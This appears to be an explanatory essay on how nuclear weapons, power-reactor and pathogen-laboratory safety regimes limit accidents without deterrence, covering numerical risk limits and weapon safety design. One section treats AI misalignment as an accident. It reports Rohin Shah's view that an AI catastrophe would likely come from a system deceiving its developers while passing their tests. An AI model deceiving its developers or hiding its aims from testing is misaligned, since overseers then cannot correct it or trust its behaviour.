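# How nuclear and biosafety regimes control accident risk without relying on deterrence

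## Why threats do little to prevent accidents

Nuclear weapons, nuclear power reactors and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens can each cause a catastrophe by accident. A bomber carrying hydrogen bombs can crash and burn, a reactor can lose its cooling, and a laboratory worker can catch an infection and carry it home. Since the 1940s, governments, armed forces, power companies and research institutes have built up separate safety regimes, made up of rules, equipment and working habits, to keep such accidents rare. An accident here means a harmful event that nobody intended, even if someone was careless. None of these regimes relies mainly on threats, because of how threats work.

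Public debate about nuclear weapons is mostly about how to stop governments from using them on purpose, rather than how to prevent accidents. The usual answer to deliberate use is deterrence, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, defines as "dissuading bad behavior with the threat of significant punishment." It gives the example of the Peacekeeper, an American missile that could carry ten warheads more than seven thousand miles. The United States built it to convince rivals that the punishment for aggression would outweigh any gain, but that threat could not prevent an accident such as a fire in the missile's own silo.

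### What a threat needs in order to work

Deterrence works by influencing a decision. A government thinking of attacking its neighbour can be deterred only if it can roughly foresee what the attack would bring about and is able to hold back. When someone threatens to punish the attack, the government will not attack if it believes the threat and expects the punishment to outweigh what it hopes to gain. *Understanding Deterrence*, a chapter on US defence policy, adds that success depends on how badly the aggressor wants to act and how clear the defender has been about what it wants to prevent. Strategists also speak of deterrence by denial, which means making an attack look unlikely to succeed, but deterrence ordinarily means the threat of punishment.

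An accident breaks this chain at the first link. Nobody decides that a bomb should go off because its aircraft is burning, so the threat has no decision to act on. (A president who launches missiles on a false warning is a harder case. That president does decide something, on bad information, and a threat may bear on the decision.)

The people in charge may also think an accident is impossible, or so unlikely that they ignore it. A penalty deters them only in proportion to how likely they think the accident is, so if they put the chance at zero, no penalty will deter them. Suppose an operator faces a $1 billion penalty for a disaster and puts the chance of that disaster at one in a million per year. The expected cost of the penalty is then $1,000 a year, which would not pay for much maintenance. If the true chance is one in a thousand, correcting the operator's estimate would raise that expected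 cost to $1 million a year, whereas increasing the penalty tenfold without correcting the estimate would raise it only to $10,000.

The threat of prison also adds little for people whom an accident would already put in danger. A bomber's crew will probably die in the crash that endangers its bombs, and a laboratory worker is often the first person whom an escaped pathogen infects. Financial penalties for companies are limited too, since a company cannot pay more than it owns.

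Threats work imperfectly even on people who act deliberately. Research on criminal law suggests that potential offenders often do not know the relevant rule, or know it but fail to apply it when they act. Nuclear deterrence can also make accidents more likely, because a force that exists to retaliate has to be ready. During the Cold War, American policymakers kept bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air, knowingly accepting some accident risk in exchange for readiness. One of those bombers crashed in Greenland in 1968, though its bombs produced no nuclear explosion.

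### Choosing how careful to be

Incentives still matter. Although people do not choose to have accidents, they do choose how carefully to work, and a threat can influence that choice.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes how one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Nobody at Uber wanted the death, but the engineers chose to disable the brake, and the prospect of a fine or a lawsuit might have changed that choice. Zwetsloot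 and Dafoe conclude that more and better engineers would not have been enough, because the pressure on them would have remained.

Cases like this have led some AI researchers to distrust the word "accident". Krueger (2023) argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future) that the word absolves developers who should have known better. In the discussion that followed, Krueger wrote, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Others disagreed. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes wanted some word to distinguish catastrophes that a system's builders wanted from those they did not.

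The nuclear industry's use of the word "accident" supports the replies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes the reference standards for nuclear safety, defines an accident in its 2022 glossary as any unintended event, including operating errors, whose actual or potential consequences matter for safety. An accident can therefore be somebody's fault. But Krueger's complaint is still important for understanding threats, because the more the people in charge knew about a danger, the more choice they had, and the more a threat could have influenced them.

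How much care people take without any threat depends largely on who gets hurt. If a technology mostly harms its own users, they have good reason to improve it or give it up. Airline passengers, for example, would stop flying if the risk of a crash outweighed the value of the trip. Technologies that harm outsiders are more worrying. When nuclear-armed American bombers flew over Greenland, Denmark bore part of the risk. It had declared its territory free of nuclear weapons, but this did not stop the flights, and it could not make the bombs safer itself.

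Self-interest may be enough to make bridges and aeroplanes safe, because people are less willing to build or use a technology the more unsafe it is, and everybody has some reason to fix its faults. It is less likely to be enough when a rival is close behind, and least likely for weapons, because a government that fears invasion will accept a great deal of risk to have them.

### Three hazards and the people responsible for them

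A nuclear weapon contains conventional explosive that can burn or detonate in a crash or fire. This could scatter radioactive metal over the surroundings or, at worst, cause an unintended nuclear explosion. In the United States, the Department of Energy's laboratories design the warheads and the armed forces store and carry them, so the government that owns the weapons also oversees their safety. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) cover only peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors, does not license nuclear weapons.

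Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so operators have to keep cooling it. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and may release radioactive material beyond the plant. The IAEA calls an accident severe when it exceeds what the designers had to plan for and significantly damages the core. Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 were severe accidents with large releases. The IAEA places the prime responsibility for safety on the plant's operator and treats regulation as a national task. Its principles bind a state only in operations that the agency assists, although many governments have written its standards into their national rules.

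Because pathogens replicate, a quantity of virus too small to see can infect a laboratory worker, who may infect others before feeling ill. Many laboratory-acquired infections spread no further than the worker, but the worst accidents could cause an outbreak outside the laboratory or, at the extreme, a pandemic. The institution that runs the laboratory is the first to be responsible for safety, often through a biosafety committee of its own staff. National authorities add rules that differ considerably between countries, and the World Health Organization publishes guidance but does not license laboratories.

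### Tools that do not depend on anyone's fear

People in all three fields make mistakes in good faith, so safety engineers look for protections that still work when someone is wrong. The oldest is a series of barriers. A typical power reactor has metal tubes around the fuel, a steel vessel around the core and a thick containment building around the vessel. Engineers call this defence in depth. The IAEA explains that if one layer fails for any reason, the others can still prevent the harm. Security staff use the same idea against thieves and saboteurs. Its weak point is common-cause failure, in which a single event or flaw defeats several barriers together. For example, a flood can disable three backup generators at once if they are all in the same basement.

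Passive safety relies on physical properties, so it needs no human action, power or signal when something goes wrong. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods, which absorb neutrons, above the core. If the power fails, the magnets release the rods, which fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. This happens even if the operator was sure the power would never fail.

Licensing and inspection let someone other than the operator judge whether a plant or laboratory is safe. Before starting work, the operator must get a licence by showing a regulator that the site is safe enough. Inspectors then check whether the site still matches what the operator described. The regulator can threaten to withdraw the licence, but inspections also give the operator information. An inspector who finds a corroded pipe can tell the operator about a problem it may not have known about before that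 problem causes a disaster, whereas a penalty comes only afterwards.

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. The IAEA groups near misses with accidents as incidents that safety measures should prevent. A near-miss report describes what happened so that others can fix the fault before it kills someone. Heavy punishment can discourage these reports, because a technician who expects to lose a job over an error has a strong reason to hide it.

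Whether anyone files the report, or acts on it, depends on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine whether an organisation puts safety first in practice. Safety culture is the hardest of these tools to inspect. Uber's car had an emergency brake, but the engineers' priorities led them to turn it off.

### Building a misaligned system by mistake

The same question has come up for artificial intelligence because of how developers make it. They choose training data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system until it scores well. No one writes a modern AI system's behaviour line by line, and the procedure can leave the system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, a fault researchers call misalignment. A misaligned system may still pass every test the developers thought to run.

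Suppose a company has tested its AI system and sincerely believes it is aligned, and a foreign government threatens to retaliate against anyone who releases a misaligned one. The company's managers may believe the threat and still release the system, because they think the threat doesn't apply to them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal to use the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure to discourage any one state from trying to dominate through superintelligence. That threat is aimed at a deliberate act, but a developer with no wish to dominate could still produce a misaligned system by accident.

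Shah compared AI risk with nuclear strategy in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* in August 2019. Under mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff between the nuclear powers, each side needs to be able to hurt the other. Shah argued that an AI catastrophe would hurt the developer who caused it even if no one retaliated.

A nuclear war would also ruin the country that started it, but only because its rival would fire back, which is why the rival has to threaten to do so. A developer who releases an AI system capable of wiping out humanity will die even if no rival retaliates, so the release already carries the punishment that a rival would otherwise have to threaten.

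Shah thought institutions would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He very roughly estimated a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future.

Even in a race, a well-informed developer has some reason to stop. Suppose two developers have each skipped so many safety precautions that either one's system is about 99% likely to cause a catastrophe. If one withdraws and the other uses the extra time to reduce its risk to 1%, the one that withdrew loses the race but very likely survives, which is a better outcome for anyone who would rather lose than die. But each would prefer the other to withdraw first, so both may continue. This reasoning also assumes that both know these risks.

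Shah's own account shows why that last assumption is the weak one. He thought that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly do so by deceiving people. A deceived developer would fear death but wrongly believe that its system was safe. Shah's answer was that smaller deceptions would probably come to light earlier, and that developers would then correct the underlying fault instead of patching the symptom. He gave most weight to the expectation that AI would improve gradually enough for this to happen. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or perhaps more, though he was even less sure of this figure than of his others. Developers in that case would be just as afraid of extinction but would have had no near misses to learn from.

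## Setting a numerical limit on accident risk

Fear of an accident gives people a reason to be careful, but not a standard for how careful to be. No weapon, reactor or laboratory is perfectly safe, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. For years American officials avoided setting a numerical limit. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, told Congress that the probability of dangerous reactor accidents should come down to "an acceptable minimum", but did not say what that minimum was.

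A figure such as "one in a million" means little without a stated event, unit and set of conditions. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shows how much the event matters. In 1973, staff at the Atomic Energy Commission suggested that a serious reactor accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, defining a serious accident as one that exceeded the radiation doses in the rules on where to build reactors. Three years later, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed the same figure but defined a serious accident as one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, which made its limit looser.

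The unit matters just as much, because a limit of one in a million per weapon is very different from a limit of one in a million per year for a whole arsenal. A bomb in a storage bunker and a bomb in a burning aircraft also need separate figures, because a bomb is far more dangerous in a fire.

### Borrowing a figure from natural disasters

The US Army made an early attempt to set a numerical limit on accidental nuclear explosions in 1955. Its analysts listed the major American catastrophes of the previous fifty years and worked out what size of nuclear explosion would have done similar damage. They reasoned that since the country had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate. For peacetime they proposed a maximum of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for weapons above ten megatons, and one in 125 years for weapons of one to ten kilotons.

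In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman tried to reconstruct the arithmetic. He assumed that natural disasters killed about 500 Americans a year and that the Army would accept the same average toll from accidental explosions. One explosion in 100,000 years would then have to kill 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time, which Hellman thought ridiculous. The document he was analysing, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), partly explains the figure. Its peacetime rates were only about a tenth of the natural-disaster rate, which reduces the implied toll to five million, high but not absurd for a very large bomb exploding over a city.

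The Army's rates applied to the whole country, but a designer needs a limit for one weapon. To convert between them, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project multiplied the acceptable number of explosions per year by the years a weapon would be in service, then divided by the number of such weapons. Suppose the country accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accidental explosion among 1,000 large bombs that each last ten years. Each bomb may then have a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding during its life. The Project set that limit for all but the smallest weapons in storage, and allowed more risk for weapons loaded on aircraft or otherwise ready for use.

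Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a 2014 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, gives much more alarming odds from this work. For weapons loaded on planes, it puts the chance per decade at one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100% for an atomic bomb. These appear to be intermediate results for lower-yield weapons. The Project calculated them before proposing stricter limits.

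The Project itself called the Army's figures debatable. It noted that people tend to treat an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would blame a nuclear accident on "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists. The requirements that designers received also counted only failed components, although the Project guessed that human error was about ten times as likely to set off a weapon.

### The Walske criteria

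By the mid-1960s, a typical requirement limited the chance of an accidental detonation from component failure to one in a million during storage, transport, handling and maintenance. It did not specify a unit for this probability, so nobody could be sure whether a given design met the requirement. According to Weaver, some agencies calculated the chance of a nuclear explosion assuming that an accident had already happened, while others also multiplied in the chance of the accident, which made the same weapon look much safer.

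Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, saw that this was a political problem as well as a technical one. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) recounts the discussions, which began in 1967. If the requirement meant one in a million per weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 weapons carried a risk of about 1 in 100, which no official could defend. Sandia's engineers, however, had been aiming for one in a million per weapon in each accident. Walske suggested separate limits for accidents and everyday conditions, and the group agreed on one in a billion per weapon for everyday conditions. Across 10,000 weapons, that gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 over their lifetimes, which Walske considered probably acceptable.

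Walske issued the new standards on 14 March 1968, and they have hardly changed since. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its current handbook, lists them together with a third requirement, one-point safety:

- In normal environments, meaning the conditions a weapon is expected to meet in ordinary handling and use, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
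- In abnormal environments, such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike, the chance must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.
- If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

The limits for normal and abnormal environments apply until the weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use. The four-pound threshold in the one-point requirement is meant to separate a conventional explosion from a nuclear one. Some press reports say four kilotons, which is two million times too large and more than a quarter of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

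The one-point safety rule was also ambiguous. Its older wording barred a yield above four pounds without giving a probability. Stevens describes a case in which the chance of a nuclear yield was about 1 in 1,000 if the explosive detonated at one particular spot. The chance of an accident starting at exactly that spot was perhaps another 1 in 1,000, so the combined chance was the desired one in a million. A letter of 3 April 1968 tightened the wording to cover a detonation starting at "any one point". Designers then had to meet the limit at the worst spot and could no longer count the chance that an accident would miss it.

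Walske told the AEC that the new standards should not add to development times or costs. That was optimistic, because the laboratories had to invent new kinds of safety devices to meet the standards.

### What the limits allow for a whole arsenal

The limit allows each weapon a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating in normal environments over its service life. For a weapon in service for 30 years, that is about 1 in 30 billion per year. An arsenal of 10,000 such weapons that only just met the limit would have about a 1 in 3 million chance per year of an accidental detonation in those environments.

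Richard Brodie, a Sandia engineer, described the goal differently in a 1987 history. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarizes his version as an annual risk of no more than one in a million, in either normal or abnormal environments, for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. The limit for normal environments meets that goal by a factor of three.

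The limit for abnormal environments may not meet Brodie's goal, because it does not restrict the number of accidents. At one in a million per weapon per accident, the arsenal meets the goal only if, on average, no more than one weapon a year is in an accident. Sandia later learned that at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968, or about 66 a year. Many of these events were probably too mild to count as abnormal environments. If all of them did count, even weapons that met Walske's standard would have carried a combined risk of about 1 in 15,000 per year, some 66 times the goal. An air force can therefore greatly reduce the risk just by flying its bombs less.

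It was also unclear how anyone could show that a weapon met the limits. Stevens, who took charge of Sandia's nuclear safety department in 1968, saw contractors claim probabilities as low as 1 in 100 billion when no data could support them. He and a colleague at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, agreed not to attach probabilities to their safety analyses. His department instead looked for designs whose behaviour in a fire it could predict from physical principles. Stevens wanted the public to understand that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2022). On this view, a numerical limit is still a useful target for designers, but it does not measure the actual risk.

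### Safety goals for reactors

Reactor regulators began to set their own figures after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The following year, the NRC's advisory committee proposed a trial set, under which large-scale melting of the fuel should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. It did not propose a much lower figure because it doubted that anyone could demonstrate one, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. The committee also compared reactors with coal plants, whose pollution it estimated kills 10 to 200 people per 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two.

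The NRC adopted its final policy in 1986. Like the Army in 1955, it started from risks that the public already lives with, but it asked for a much smaller fraction of them. The NRC restated the two numerical objectives in 2000:

- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

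Reactor accidents may add at most 0.1% to the annual risk of accidental death for someone living near the plant. If other accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, that limit is 5 in 10 million. Many commenters from the industry had wanted a limit of 1%.

These objectives are hard to apply directly, because an analyst has to estimate the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation as well as the accident. NRC staff therefore rely on two subsidiary figures. The estimated chance of severe fuel damage, called the core damage frequency, should be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The estimated frequency of a large early release, one that happens before people nearby can evacuate, should be below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

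Both figures came after the 1986 policy, though people often attribute them to it. The Commission endorsed the core damage figure in 1990, and the early-release figure entered its guidance in 1998. The 1986 statement proposed, for further study, that a large release of any kind should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but the staff never agreed on a workable definition of "large".

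The NRC noted in 2000 that the policy was not a regulation, so its figures were not legal limits, although it influenced decisions such as whether to require improvements at existing plants. The figures apply to each reactor separately, so the risk adds up across reactors, as with Walske's figure. If a hundred reactors each just met the core damage figure, one core would be damaged per century on average. With four hundred reactors, roughly the number in the world, it would be one every 25 years.

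### Why laboratories have no such number

No regulator appears to have set a maximum probability for the escape of a pathogen from a laboratory. In its biosafety manual, the World Health Organization asks laboratories to rate the likelihood and consequences of an accident in words, such as "unlikely" or "severe", and to judge whether the combination is acceptable. American rules for the most dangerous pathogens require a safety plan that matches the risk, but they do not set a figure either. Some equipment does have numerical limits. A high-efficiency air filter, for example, has to catch at least 99.97% of particles of a standard test size, but that limit does not cover other routes of escape, such as an infected worker leaving the building.

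Britain comes closest to setting such a limit for laboratories. Its Health and Safety Executive, which inspects laboratories along with other workplaces, has suggested since 2001 that an annual risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is generally intolerable. These guidelines cover all kinds of work and concern the risk to an individual, so they are poorly suited to an infection that might spread to millions of people.

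The best argument for a numerical limit is that risks add up across laboratories. If 1,000 laboratories each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting an outbreak, together they would start one about every ten years, even though the risk at each laboratory is small. Local safety committees that judge one project at a time will not notice this. Some epidemiologists, including Marc Lipsitch of Harvard, have also argued that funders need numerical estimates to decide whether experiments that could make viruses more transmissible are worth the danger.

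Critics of a numerical limit usually argue that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to enforce it. Many countries do not collect reports of laboratory accidents systematically, and the risk depends heavily on human error, which varies with the person, the procedure and the pathogen. For a livestock-disease laboratory in Kansas, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2010 assessment implied a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth disease would escape and infect animals outside over the laboratory's 50-year life. After changes to the design and the analysis, the department's 2012 estimate was 0.11%, more than 600 times lower. Reviewers from the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, doubted the new figure, partly because they thought its assumptions about human error were too optimistic. Under a 1% limit, for example, the laboratory would have failed on the 2010 estimate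 and passed on the 2012 one, and the regulator's decision would have depended largely on whose assumptions about human error it accepted.

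## Designing nuclear weapons that stay safe in a crash or fire

In a modern nuclear weapon, conventional explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium called the pit. When the explosive goes off in the right way, it squeezes the pit until a nuclear chain reaction starts. To meet the limit of one in a million per accident, designers have to make sure that this can happen on the president's order but not in a burning aircraft.

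### Taking the core out

The oldest safety method was to keep the nuclear material and the explosive apart. Early American bombs had removable cores, which stayed outside the weapon until shortly before use. In February 1950, the crew of a B-36 bomber with mechanical trouble dropped their bomb over the Pacific, off British Columbia, and bailed out. Weaver calls this the first recorded American nuclear weapon accident, and four more followed that year. None of them could have caused a nuclear explosion, because a bomb without its core can produce only a conventional explosion.

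Safety engineers would rank eliminating a hazard first. The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), which governs the department's nuclear weapons work, requires staff to do this wherever it is practical. Where it is not, they should use engineered protections, preferably passive ones, and rely on rules and procedures only when engineering is not enough.

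In the late 1950s the United States nevertheless moved to sealed weapons, which leave the factory with the nuclear material already inside. Sealed weapons were safer for the people who handled them. The military also wanted weapons that were ready to use at once, and inserting a core takes time and requires a crew, which a missile doesn't have.

From then on, safety depended on keeping electricity away from the detonators. In many bombs, a small motor running on ordinary aircraft power moved a switch between "safe" and "ready". In a crash, a loose wire could carry the same power to the motor. A crew member could also bump the control or play with it out of boredom. Other safety devices responded to the acceleration or air pressure of a real bombing run, but a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same conditions. In one such fall, at Goldsboro, North Carolina,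 in 1961, a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

### Keeping stray electricity out

Sandia's engineers studied burned circuit boards and found that ordinary components failed in ways they could not predict. They could not foresee every accident either, so they decided to put the parts that a detonation requires inside a protected region, guarded by a few components whose failures they could predict. They called this approach Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), Sandia developed it in 1972, and the Air Force's B61-5 bomb was the first weapon to have it, in 1977. The approach has four principles: isolation, incompatibility, inoperability and independence.

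Isolation protects against stray electricity from lightning, a power surge or a torn cable. Designers enclose the detonators and their firing circuits in a metal barrier. Electricity flows around the outside, much as lightning flows around the body of a car without harming the people inside.

A complete barrier would also keep out the real signal to arm the weapon, so designers leave a small opening and cover it with a strong link, a mechanical switch built to stay in its safe position during an accident, even one that destroys the switch.

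Incompatibility protects the strong link against false signals. Older motor-driven switches moved whenever they received power, and many wires in an aircraft carry power. A strong link moves only when it receives one particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses. Its designers check that lightning, static and other natural sources are extremely unlikely to produce this pattern. The Department of Defense compares the strong link to a combination lock in its handbook, but unlike most combination locks, a strong link locks permanently in the safe position after a single wrong pattern.

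Modern weapons need two strong links, each with its own pattern. The first link's pattern shows that a person intends to use the weapon. Someone has to enter this pattern because the weapon does not store it, so damage inside the weapon cannot release it. The second link opens only after the weapon has followed the right path. A ballistic missile's warhead, for example, leaves the atmosphere and re-enters it in a predictable way that sensors can detect. The second link therefore does not open if the warhead burns in its silo or falls off a lorry.

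Inoperability protects against accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. Fires of jet fuel or rocket propellant are among the most common weapon accidents, and they can weaken or melt even exotic alloys. Since no barrier can survive every fire, designers make sure that the weapon stops working before the barrier fails. They design a part that is essential for detonation, such as a capacitor, to fail permanently at a temperature well below the one that would destroy the strong links. This part, called the weak link, works rather like a household fuse. Some weapons also have weak links that fail when crushed.

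The weak link has to fail before the strong link does, so designers try to put the two side by side. If they were at opposite ends of the weapon, a fire at one end could destroy the strong link while the weak link was still cool.

### Multiplying small chances

Engineers cannot prove by testing alone that a switch fails in only one accident in a million. To be 95% confident of that failure rate, they would have to test about three million switches under accident conditions without any failures. About 3,000 such tests would be enough for a rate of one in a thousand.

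Independence lets designers combine several modest figures into a very small one. A panel of three physicists reviewed the American arsenal for Congress in 1990. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, reported that tests and analysis supported a failure rate of less than one in a thousand for a single strong link, over a very broad range of accidents. If a weapon has two protective subsystems that each fail once in a thousand accidents, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is:

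1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

With three such subsystems, it is:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

These results match Walske's limits for accidents and for everyday conditions.

The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one subsystem does not make the others more likely to fail. Suppose that 1% of the first subsystem's failures have a cause that also defeats the second, such as a bad batch of metal used in both. The chance that this cause defeats both is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit for accidents. If a third subsystem were made from the same metal, the designers would calculate a chance of one in a billion, but the true figure would still be about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

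Designers therefore try to make the subsystems different. If the two strong links have different patterns, for example, a signal that happens to match one will not open the other. This does not protect against a bad batch of metal. Weaver warns that true independence becomes harder to achieve as a weapon becomes more complex.

The Department of Energy applies the same principle to the people who assemble and repair weapons. They must have two independent protections against every credible chain of events that could end in an accidental detonation. The department prefers one to act as early in the chain as possible and the other as late as possible, so that a single event is less likely to defeat both.

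Experts disagree about how far to trust the resulting figures. Weaver holds that a weapon that properly applies the four principles will meet Walske's limits in any accident. Drell and colleagues, like Stevens, thought that nobody could confirm such figures for every contingency. They advised the laboratories to look for the largest remaining risks and develop technologies to remove them. Their caution seems justified, because a figure of one in a million depends on failures being independent, which is very hard to test. A shared flaw that appears in one accident in 100,000 would probably not show up in a few thousand tests.

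### Always and never

Officials want a weapon that always works on command and never detonates otherwise, but each strong link added to prevent accidental detonation is another part that could fail when the president wants to use the weapon. If each strong link opens correctly 999 times out of 1,000, two in a row would cause about 2 in 1,000 weapons to fail on command, and three would cause about 3 in 1,000 to fail.

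The armed forces have often been reluctant to accept this seemingly small drawback to make an accidental detonation a thousand times less likely. In the late 1950s, Sandia's engineers wanted to add sensors to ballistic missile warheads so that they could not arm unless they were in flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. Pentagon policy in 1984 still called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which left open how much safety the military would give up. The House Armed Services Committee's panel found that Cold War weapons programmes had treated safety as less urgent than military requirements.

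The Department of Defense's handbook distinguishes reliability, which concerns what has to work for a weapon to detonate, from safety, which concerns how the weapon fails. For example, a bomb that can never explode is safe but unreliable.

Safety and reliability conflict less in an accident than in ordinary use. A weapon has to be reliable only in normal environments, which include its wartime use. It doesn't have to work after a plane crash, so designers can let the crash ruin it. A weak link therefore barely reduces the weapon's reliability, provided that it survives the heat and vibration of ordinary service. A link that is too weak may fail on a hot day and leave the military with a dud.

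### When the explosive goes off anyway

Strong links and weak links control electricity, but a fire or an impact can set off the conventional explosive directly. Designers guard against this with one-point safety. To produce a full nuclear explosion, the explosive has to squeeze the pit evenly from all sides. An explosion that starts at a single point squeezes it unevenly, and designers choose the shape and materials so that this will almost certainly not produce a significant nuclear yield. The Department of Energy's 2026 order still requires weapons to achieve this "without the use of a safing device", so the protection does not depend on a mechanism that could jam or be left in the wrong position.

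Designers have sometimes been wrong about how safe a design was. In the late 1980s, faster supercomputers let them simulate explosions in three dimensions instead of two. Drell and colleagues reported that the older simulations had been inadequate and sometimes misleading. Some warheads already in service had a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation than the experts had believed.

The same panel wanted the laboratories to reconsider keeping the plutonium and the explosive separate. One of its ideas was a weapon that would hold the plutonium in a hardened capsule, apart from the explosive, until someone armed it, much like the old removable core. The panel thought the added safety might matter more than any extra weight or loss of reliability. Such a weapon would rely on a device to keep the parts separate, so the panel also asked the government to reconsider its rule that one-point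 safety must come from the design alone, but the 2026 order keeps that rule.

A weapon that explodes without a nuclear yield can still turn its plutonium into dust fine enough to inhale. Drell and colleagues estimated that one such explosion could contaminate about 100 square kilometres and cost more than half a billion dollars to clean up. A fire without an explosion would contaminate about one square kilometre.

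Insensitive high explosive makes such an explosion much less likely. The panel's figures suggest that ordinary explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind needs an impact at 1,200 miles per hour or more. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that produces warheads, told Congress that its explosives specialists considered this the greatest single improvement possible in weapon safety. NNSA's *W78 Replacement Program (W87-1)* (2018) also describes how it changes work at the Pantex plant in Texas, where technicians assemble warheads. They have to handle weapons with ordinary explosive one at a time, in rooms that would collapse to contain a blast, but can work on several weapons with insensitive explosive in the same room.

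A fire can spread plutonium even without an explosion, so some weapons have a fire-resistant pit, in which a continuous barrier contains the plutonium even when it melts. Designs in 1990 could withstand an aircraft fuel fire of about 1,000°C for several hours, but might not withstand burning missile propellant, which is much hotter. The pits would also fail if the explosive around them detonated, so the panel thought they were mainly worth adding to weapons that already had insensitive explosive.

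### Why some warheads lack these features

Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as ordinary explosive, so a weapon needs more of it and becomes larger and heavier. This was a problem for nuclear artillery shells, which had to fit inside gun barrels as narrow as 155 millimetres. The United States introduced insensitive explosive in 1979, but by the start of 1990 only a quarter of its weapons had it.

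In 1983, officials chose ordinary explosive over insensitive explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile. With insensitive explosive, the missile would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, lose perhaps 10% of its range, or carry warheads with a modestly smaller yield. Officials considered the safety benefit insignificant because the Navy handles and deploys these missiles far from most people.

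Drell and colleagues questioned that decision because the warheads surround the missile's third-stage motor, which contains a propellant that can detonate. If it detonated while a crane was loading the missile into a submarine, fragments might hit a warhead in several places at once, and one-point safety does not cover an explosion that starts at several points. A safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4%. The Navy could also have avoided this particular danger by loading the missile first and attaching the warheads afterwards. The Department of Energy's 2026 order lists safety against explosions at several points as a subject for research but sets no limit for it.

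### The American stockpile in 2026

The W88 still uses conventional explosive. According to *Updated weapons head to sea* (Spivey, 2026), engineers began a programme in 2012 to replace the warhead's arming and firing equipment and improve its protection against lightning. In 2015 the Nuclear Weapons Council, which brings together defence and energy officials, told them to replace the explosive as well, and they used fresh conventional explosive instead of the insensitive kind. NNSA (2025) announced in December 2025 that it had finished the last of the upgraded warheads.

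Officials made a different choice for the W78, a warhead for land-based missiles. Its outer shell has too little room for insensitive explosive, so NNSA is replacing the whole warhead with a new one, the W87-1, in a larger shell. In 2018, NNSA estimated that the W87-1 would cost $8.6 billion to $14.8 billion, not counting new plutonium pits. It estimated that refurbishing the W78 with its old type of explosive would cost $8.5 billion to $14.3 billion, so the safer explosive appeared to add little to the cost.

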